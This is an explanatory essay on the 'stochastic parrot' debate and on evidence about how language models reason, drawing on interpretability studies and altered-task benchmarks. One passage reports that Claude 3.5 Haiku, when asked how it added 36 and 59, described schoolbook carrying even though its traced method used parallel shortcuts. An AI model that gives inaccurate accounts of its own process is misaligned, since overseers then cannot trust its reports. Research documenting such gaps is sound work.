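In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller made a prediction that has since been tested. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story without a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", because it requires interpreting the words in the world of arithmetic.

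The prediction failed within the year. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, a base model trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included worked examples. Language models now do sums of this size easily.

Defenders of the argument can respond that addition turned out not to require meaning. Bender and Koller prepared the same response for translation in advance. They wrote that if a model trained only on unpaired texts in two languages ever translated as well as one trained on paired sentences, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This response is consistent, but if every success shows that the task never needed meaning, engineers can't use the argument to predict which tasks a model will fail.

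### What Bender and Mitchell say now

In May 2026 Bender published replies to common misconceptions about the phrase. She treats it as a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. On this view, experiments like those of Zimmerman and colleagues test a hypothesis the 2021 paper never proposed. She has a point, since the paper proposed no experiment and mostly warned about risks. But a description can still be inaccurate, and whether a trained network contains a model of the world or combines words "haphazardly" are questions of fact.

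Bender has also made claims that a simple test could refute. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Read literally, this is false. If half the shop's emails ask for refunds, tossing a coin would classify about 50% of them correctly, and a classifier that gets 95% right on a large sample isn't right just by chance. She may have meant that nothing in the training ties the text to the truth. That is a better claim about base models, but it doesn't fit models trained with rewards for correct answers.

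Mitchell narrowed the phrase differently in a March 2026 essay, applying it to language models but not to the larger AI systems that contain them. She explained that "parroting" refers to learning by next-token prediction, not to playing back whole passages. She also presented the phrase as a defence against the common error of inferring a humanlike mind from fluent language.

Her distinction makes the phrase more accurate but less useful to builders. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results is a larger system than the model inside it, so calling the model a parrot does not establish what the agent can do. Salvaggio has stopped using the metaphor for agents, partly because of Mitchell's essay and partly because people stop listening when they hear it. Bender urged him not to give it up merely because of the hostile reaction, some of which she attributes to misogyny.

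### Seven claims under one name

People who call models stochastic parrots often mean different things. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher David Manheim separates seven claims and judges each one. He argues that the shared phrase makes people seem to agree when they don't, and lets critics who lose the argument over one claim move to another without admitting it. Some people on the other side refute only the crudest claim and then announce that they have refuted the whole critique.

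| Name | Claim | Manheim's verdict | Could a test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model is only a table of how often tokens follow one another | Dead | Yes |
| Optimisation artifact | Apparent skill is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar inputs | Ill or dead | Yes |
| Frozen | A model can't update its beliefs, because its weights are fixed | Dead | Yes, unless only changes to weights count |
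| Unreasoning | The internal process is the wrong kind to be reasoning | Ill or dead | Only if the critic specifies the process |
| Teleological | A model has no goals of its own | Ill | Only if goals mean patterns of behaviour |
| Social normative | A model can't take responsibility for what it asserts | Valid within limits | No, it concerns social standing |
| Spiritual | A model lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | Impossible to kill | No |

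Some of these judgments are hasty. Manheim attributes the Markovian claim to the 2021 paper, but a commenter pointed out that Bender and colleagues describe big steps from early word-counting models to modern networks. The commenter reads them as making the weaker claim that a model predicts how likely a token is from its context. That claim is correct for base models, but the commenter thinks it no longer applies after post-training.

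Manheim's statement that language models are not Markovian depends on what counts as the state. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. If the state is the entire context, a language model with a fixed maximum context technically fits the definition, but the label is uninformative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are 50,000^1,000 possible full contexts, or about 10^4,699. No table could list them, so the claim that a model looks up frequencies in a table is false. The network has to calculate its probabilities some other way.

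The same commenter pointed out that none of the seven claims covers grounding, the connection between words and things in the world, although this is the main subject of the octopus story. A test could refute the claim that a model can't match words to objects in pictures, but not the claim that only a creature with a body can mean anything by a word.

The commenter also suggests that any of these claims can be either descriptive, and so open to evidence, or prescriptive, meaning that it stipulates what may count as reasoning or meaning. For example, "Models can't update on new information" is a descriptive claim, and it is shown to be false when a model uses a fact that first appears in its prompt. If a sceptic replies that using information from a prompt doesn't count as updating, that claim is prescriptive, and no performance could refute it. The commenter suspects that sceptics have moved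 towards prescriptive claims as models have improved. That would fit the history of "three plus five", though some sceptics held such views from the start.

Recent philosophical papers disagree in a similar way. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the parrot metaphor no longer fits reasoning models, and warns that picturing them as harmless parrots could weaken the demand for regulation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) places models somewhere between random processes and abductive reasoning, which means inferring a likely explanation from evidence. Much of their disagreement is about whether producing the right inferences is enough to count as reasoning.

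### Which claims should alter a design

A claim associated with the phrase "stochastic parrot" should change a design if it predicts different output or affects who is responsible for the output. The claim that models are brittle predicts different output. If it is true for a task, the shop needs to test its classifier on unusual emails before relying on it. Whether it is true varies by task and model, so engineers can't determine it from the phrase alone.

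In most products, a model's weights don't change while customers use it. Engineers still need this fact from the frozen claim, which Manheim rejects. The model can use a correction that appears in its context, but if an employee corrects the answer to the kettle email, the harness has to save the correction and add it to later prompts. Lin distinguishes three places where a product can hold information: the weights, the current context and external storage. Designers who confuse them may rely on memory the model doesn't have, or store customers' data without realising it.

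Grounding matters for a similar reason. The model's only information about the cracked lid comes from the customer's email. If refunds depend on whether the shop sent a faulty kettle, the software needs the delivery record or a photograph. A human clerk would need the same evidence, so the engineer can add this check without deciding whether the model understands the word "kettle".

Claims about a system's goals need more care as the system gets more freedom. A classifier that returns "yes" or "no" can't do much with any goal. An agent that can issue payments could do damage by persistently pursuing the wrong outcome, and limiting its permissions would help whether or not its goals are genuine.

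Neither the spiritual claim nor the prescriptive versions of the others should change the shop's software. If two classifiers gave the same answers to every possible email, and a philosopher established that only one of them truly reasons, the shop would still have no reason to test them differently or to prefer either. Consciousness could matter for how people ought to treat a system, but that is a separate question from whether it sorts emails correctly.

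Accountability meets the second condition and remains an issue as models improve. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) accepts the parrot thesis in full and argues that regulators should ask other questions, such as whose viewpoints a model reproduces and how anyone can audit this. Courts have begun to deal with responsibility for individual statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, the tribunal held the airline liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. If the shop's software writes "we will refund you", the shop may well have to pay. Its engineers should therefore decide which promises the software may make, keep a record of them, and name an employee who can correct a wrong one.

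## Does predicting the next token rule out reasoning?

No test can settle whether language models reason until someone specifies which process counts as reasoning. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't show that prediction is all it does, or that it doesn't reason. Sceptics who argue otherwise often haven't specified what they mean by reasoning. Calling something a "reasoning model" doesn't show that it reasons either. Researchers have had to look inside the networks, where they have found reasoning on some tasks and shortcuts on others.

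### Five ways to reach an answer

Very different processes can produce the same right answer, and an engineer who knows which one a model uses can predict where it will fail.

| Process | Definition | Everyday example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding an answer stored earlier for the same question | Reading a friend's number from a contact list | Questions with no stored answer |
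| Matching by surface similarity | Giving the answer that went with past cases that look like this one | Binning an envelope because it looks like last week's junk mail | Cases that look alike but differ in what matters |
| Shortcuts, or heuristics | Combining several rules, each of which is right often or over a limited range | Guessing that a shop is open because the lights are on and there are cars outside | Cases where the rules mislead |
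| General procedure | Following operations that give the right answer for every input of a certain kind, whatever its content | Putting any pile of names in alphabetical order | Slips in carrying it out, or inputs of another kind |
| Reasoning | Reaching an answer through steps that support one another and on which the answer depends | Seeing that a neighbour's car is gone, inferring that she is at work, and so not ringing her bell | A false premise or a bad step |

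People who call a model a pattern matcher usually mean that it matches by surface similarity, though some also include retrieval and shortcuts. The processes can overlap, because a step in reasoning may be a retrieved fact or the result of a general procedure.

The definition of a general procedure follows a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which Millière and Buckner use in their survey. Shea separates computations that work only for particular contents, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from those that work for any content, such as concluding "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P".

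John Pavlus's Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through linked steps that follow logically. The definition in the table is similar, but it leaves out "sound" because people who reason badly are still reasoning. It also requires the answer to depend on the steps, because people sometimes decide first and think of reasons afterwards.

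Some philosophers define reasoning more strictly than the table does. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which rules out any system without beliefs. Others require less, to include animals and unconscious thought. The table's definition is more useful to an engineer than Boghossian's because researchers can test whether an answer depends on a step by changing the step.

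### Times tables, a giant lookup table and a chess engine

A child who recites "seven eights are fifty-six" is retrieving a stored answer. If she forgets it, she might remember that seven sevens are 49 and add another seven. She would then reach 56 by reasoning, and if she had misremembered 49 as 48, she would have said 55. For 17 × 24 she uses long multiplication, a general procedure that relies on her memorised times tables. Someone who hears only "fifty-six" can't tell whether she remembered it or worked it out. Her wrong answers would reveal more, as would her answers to questions she is unlikely to have memorised.

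In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible reply to anything an interrogator might type, because a large and clever team wrote all the replies in advance. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. The conversation may sound intelligent, but the machine only retrieves what the team reasoned out beforehand. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), most philosophers agree that the machine, now usually called Blockhead, isn't intelligent. On this view, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

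Language models aren't literally Blockheads, since they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount, but they do memorise some passages word for word. In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner therefore treat "it is only a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis for evidence to refute, much as psychologists who study animals first try to explain clever behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning.

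A conventional chess engine combines several processes. It may retrieve its first moves from a stored list of openings. After that it searches. For each legal move, it generates the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards to the move with the best guaranteed score. The search is a general procedure, while the scoring may rely on shortcuts, such as counting a pawn as one point and a queen as nine.

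The engine reasons about chess under the table's definition, because each intermediate score counts for or against a move and changing a score can change the choice. Many people will find this definition too generous because the engine doesn't know it is playing a game, but a stricter one wouldn't change any prediction about its moves.

### From objective to mechanism

Millière and Buckner call the argument from training the redescription fallacy. They trace it to the mistakes of ignoring post-training and of treating a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

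The formula for the objective shows why it can't describe the mechanism. For each token, the error that pretraining reduces is the loss:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | all tokens so far)

Suppose the text reads "36 + 59 = 95" and "95" is one token. If the network gives "95" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.30, and if it gives a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss depends only on this probability, so a network that has stored the sum and a network that adds the numbers get the same loss if they give "95" the same probability.

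Whether training produces a network that stores answers or one that computes them depends on the data and on what the network can learn easily. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a large network could store them all. There are a trillion sums of two numbers below a million, and most of them don't appear in any training text, so a network that had learned to add would do better on new sums than one that had only stored answers. However, shortcuts that handle the common sums may be enough to lower the loss.

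The argument also assumes that if a description of a system is true, the system does nothing else. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that the network also multiplies and adds numbers, so people could equally call it "just a number cruncher". That would leave out too much, and so does "just a next-token predictor". They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is good on 1970s pitchers and bad on whisking eggs. Similarly, a chess engine can look ahead even though it outputs one move at a time.

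Even the premise that a language model's objective is to predict the next token is out of date for most products, because of post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to optimise it for play, adding colours and moulds. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem never to have reworked it for that use, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice.

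This is a reasonable objection to "just", but it doesn't show that post-training changed how a model reaches its answers. Developers might have changed its tone and left its shortcuts in place. The argument also doesn't apply to base models. The distinction between objective and mechanism is the better reply because it applies to both base and post-trained models.

The objective still suggests where a model is likely to be weak. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that next-token training can itself cause planning failures, and distinguishes this problem from the familiar complaint that a model can't take back a token it has written. During training, the network sees the correct text up to each point. If the text describes a route through a maze, then once the correct first turn is in the text, the network can predict most of the later steps by following the corridor. It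 may learn to do this very well without learning to choose the first turn, which requires looking ahead. A developer therefore has reason to test a model on tasks that need planning, but not to assume that it will fail them.

### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND in the hope that it understands something, and then everyone, including the programmer, takes the name as evidence that it does. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

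The term "reasoning model" can lead to the same mistake. It describes what developers trained the model to write, and a model can write out steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Pavlus admits that putting "reasoning" in quotation marks may now look churlish, because an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The model can't have retrieved a finished solution, since none existed, and it is hard to see how surface similarity alone could have produced one. But a correct solution doesn't show how the network found it.

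Sceptical names can be wishful too, since someone who calls a model "autocomplete" has named a mechanism without looking for it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. If she is right, a model could fail to reason as people do and still do more than match patterns.

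### Looking inside: the Othello experiments

A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for the tokens. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe whether the output changes as predicted. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

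Such interventions also guard against wishful mnemonics. A researcher may label a group of activations "Texas", but the experiment would have the same result if the label were G0034.

An early and influential case is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had therefore learned to keep track of the board and use this information to predict moves.

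Later work suggests that Othello-GPT builds its representation of the board from a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together are usually right, rather than by one consistent method. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a winning one, as a chess engine does.

### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*: Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement network, not Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, they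 tested it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This suggests that the model wasn't just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

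This meets the definition of reasoning, since the answer depended on an intermediate step that supported it. The reasoning is on a very small scale, with two steps that each retrieve a stored fact. The model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, so the finding isn't unique to Claude.

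A medical case has the same form. The model read a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and had to name one more symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to examine whether the model reached the answer superficially or by connecting the relevant concepts. In the graph, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a biliary disorder.

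The poetry experiments bear most directly on the next-token argument. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model was representing possible rhymes before it had written any of the second line, even though it writes one token at a time. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

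The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. One line that originally ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A next-token predictor can therefore choose a later word and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised or their method may have missed the plan.

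Experiments in English, French and Chinese are evidence against the idea that the model only matches text that looks similar. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in each language, and the model used many of the same features for all three, although the prompts had no words in common. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

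All these cases are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. They present the cases as existence proofs, which are enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't use intermediate steps but don't show how often one does.

### Addition by parallel shortcuts

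The same method found a different process when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another group worked out the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

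This method combines shortcuts with retrieval. It works well for two-digit sums but, unlike the schoolbook procedure, doesn't guarantee the right answer for twenty-digit numbers.

The shortcuts aren't tied to the wording of arithmetic problems, though. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was active again in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that matched by surface similarity would be unlikely to connect a journal citation with "36 + 59".

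Other models also do arithmetic without a general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several open models relied on many neurons that each responded to a narrow numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. No neuron was enough on its own, but together they accounted for most of the correct answers.

A network can learn a general method for a similar task. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained and examined a tiny network that added numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples. With further training it developed a procedure that treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and it could then solve sums it hadn't seen. That network had only this task to learn, whereas a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text and may never need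 more than the shortcuts.

### Symbols inside lists of numbers

General procedures usually need to keep track of which item is in which position. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, just as 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 contain the same numbers. If a network represented each word as a list of numbers and added the lists, both sentences would get the same total. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) investigates how networks avoid this.

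Their hypothesis uses an idea from 1990 called a tensor product representation. It pairs each item, or filler, with a position, or role:

representation = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is the list of numbers for a filler, r_i is the list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b only rescale, rotate or shift the result. In a simple example that leaves out the verb, "cats" is 1, "dogs" is 3, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1). Adding the fillers without roles would give 4 for both sentences.

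The researchers fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the model's representations of the input in every layer with those from the equation and had the model answer. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

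They also edited single items. In −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the representation of 3 with that of 8, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model does not treat such inputs as unordered collections of words. Since the edits failed about one time in ten, McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model is approximately but not exactly symbolic. They also tested the equation on combinations of item and position that they had withheld when fitting it, and it did far better than chance on every task except arithmetic. The exception may be a coincidence, but arithmetic is also where other researchers found narrow shortcuts.

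McCoy and colleagues studied how the model arranges information, and they don't claim to explain how the model computes with that information. A model could represent a problem in an orderly way and still solve it by shortcuts. They point out that networks often do badly with familiar words in new positions. A network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever the subject may make mistakes when it is the object. They suggest this may be because networks develop orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in training.

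Yale publicised McCoy's research, very probably this study, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports his comparison with a pointillist painting, in which a pattern emerges from the dots only when the viewer steps back. The comparison fits because no single number in the representation stands for "subject". But the headline's "like humans" goes beyond the finding, because the study examined networks, and McCoy and colleagues leave to future research whether brains use the same arrangement.

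### Procedures and shortcuts in one model

A network may also change how it solves a task during training. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to trace variables through short programs. If a program sets a to 7, b to a and c to b, the network has to work out that c is 7. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a general mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were. Like Nanda's network, this one was trained on a single task, so the result shows that the architecture can learn such a mechanism but doesn't establish that commercial models have.

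Evidence from language models is more mixed. Some models have a circuit for syllogisms, such as "All gamblers are painters; no painters are agents; so no gamblers are agents", that works regardless of the subject. But when the valid conclusion contradicts what the model has learned about the world, that knowledge can override the circuit. People make similar mistakes, accepting bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

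An engineer should therefore ask how a model handles particular tasks and inputs, since it may follow a rule in one case and abandon it in another. Suppose the shop refunds a faulty kettle only after two replacements have failed. A model might apply this policy correctly to most emails and still approve a refund after only one has failed, because shops usually do. The engineer should test the cases where the policy differs from common practice. Engineers who rent a model can't inspect its activations, so they have to change the emails and see whether the answers change as the policy requires.

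## How performance holds up when tasks are changed or new

Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals can still learn a lot about it by changing the questions they give it. They change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, change the rules of a familiar task, or pose a problem that nobody has solved. A model that only retrieves stored answers should fail such tests, while one that follows a general procedure should usually pass. Since 2023, language models have gone from failing many of these tests to solving famous open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes in long calculations without tools, and their open-ended office work falls short of professional standards.

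### What a drop in accuracy shows

Psychologists used this method on animals long before anyone applied it to software. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell draws a lesson for AI from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans usually got them wrong, even though the sums were no harder than before. Pfungst concluded that the horse had been stopping when the questioner made a small involuntary movement at the right number of taps.

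Tests of language models seldom settle whether a model is reasoning or recalling memorised answers. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 well-known questions correctly, but only 75 of 100 altered ones. Memorised answers to the well-known questions can't explain the 75. Memorisation may explain the drop of 20, but the altered questions may also be harder for anyone, ambiguous or even impossible, or they may require longer answers than the system can write. Many studies don't check whether people also do worse on them. A high score on the altered questions isn't conclusive either, because developers can train models on them once researchers publish them.

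### Tests from 2023 and 2024

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models did well. One task was adding two-digit numbers. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits add to 63. Another task used a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and another used chess with the knights and bishops swapped. A general procedure for addition or chess should still work after these changes.

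Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check whether a model had failed because it misread the new rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, which shows whether the model carries at the right point. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, did consistently and substantially worse under the altered rules, though on most tasks the models still beat chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but often relied on procedures tied to the usual rules. This fits the shortcuts that researchers later found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A memorised rule that 6 plus 7 ends in 3 gives the wrong digit in base 9, where the sum ends in 4. But most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so the drop doesn't distinguish a model from a person who has had little practice.

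McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, began with the training objective and predicted where it would cause trouble. Because pretraining rewards likely text, they expected models to do better on common tasks and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task leaves nothing to chance. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. These were some of the results for GPT-4:

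| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The most common variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |

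A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but from the 12-place cipher it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but wrong. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. A person would find both calculations about equally hard. These failures are therefore better evidence for the pattern-matcher picture than the base 9 results are, at least for models of that time.

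In a 2024 follow-up on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the same researchers found large improvements on rare variants. But o1 was still more accurate, and wrote shorter reasoning traces, when the answer was a likely string of text. Reasoning training seems to have reduced this sensitivity to probability but not eliminated it.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and changed details that shouldn't matter, the names and numbers, 50 times in each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Most did worse than on the original questions, particularly when the numbers changed, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. The researchers suspected that some of the originals had leaked into training data.

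They also emphasised how much scores varied between the 50 sets, with a gap of more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst sets for the small model Gemma2-9B. This gap is weak evidence of fragility. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions.

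Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks cut accuracy by as much as 65 points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues attributed the drops to pattern matching, since nearly every number in a school mathematics question is needed for the answer. That is plausible, but a pupil might also subtract the five, assuming that the teacher mentioned them for a reason, and the study did not test people for comparison.

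*Humanity's First Exam* showed that current models do much better on altered questions. However, they still sometimes answer the familiar version of an altered puzzle, the mistake that the older tests exposed.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known test of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

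- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
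- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In most experiments, each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, versions of the models without reasoning traces did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. For Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near the collapse, the reasoning versions began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

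The researchers also made the task easier by putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same size. The AI critic Gary Marcus, writing in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took the paper as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases in their training data.

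#### Token limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments measured models' ability to write out answers as much as their ability to reason. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen later corrected several errors in it. Lawsen raised three main objections.

The strongest objection concerned Apple's River Crossing puzzles. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, yet Apple gave the models a score of zero for failing to solve them.

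Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens or stopped early because the answer would be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit.

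Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could produce the right algorithm, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with a solution in many textbooks.

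Apple's researchers responded by revising the paper to remove the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of tokens. Setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero didn't prevent the collapse. They refused to allow tools, comparing their test to a mathematics exam that checks whether students can integrate by hand.

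#### What the reruns found

Later experiments partly support both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed output length as an obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, used an interface that kept track of the disks for the model, and performance still collapsed.

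On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which required up to 200 correct moves, once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. This counts against Apple's suggestion that models do badly on River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare too, so the model was probably extending a repeating pattern of crossings, which is closer to following a general procedure than to recalling a solution.

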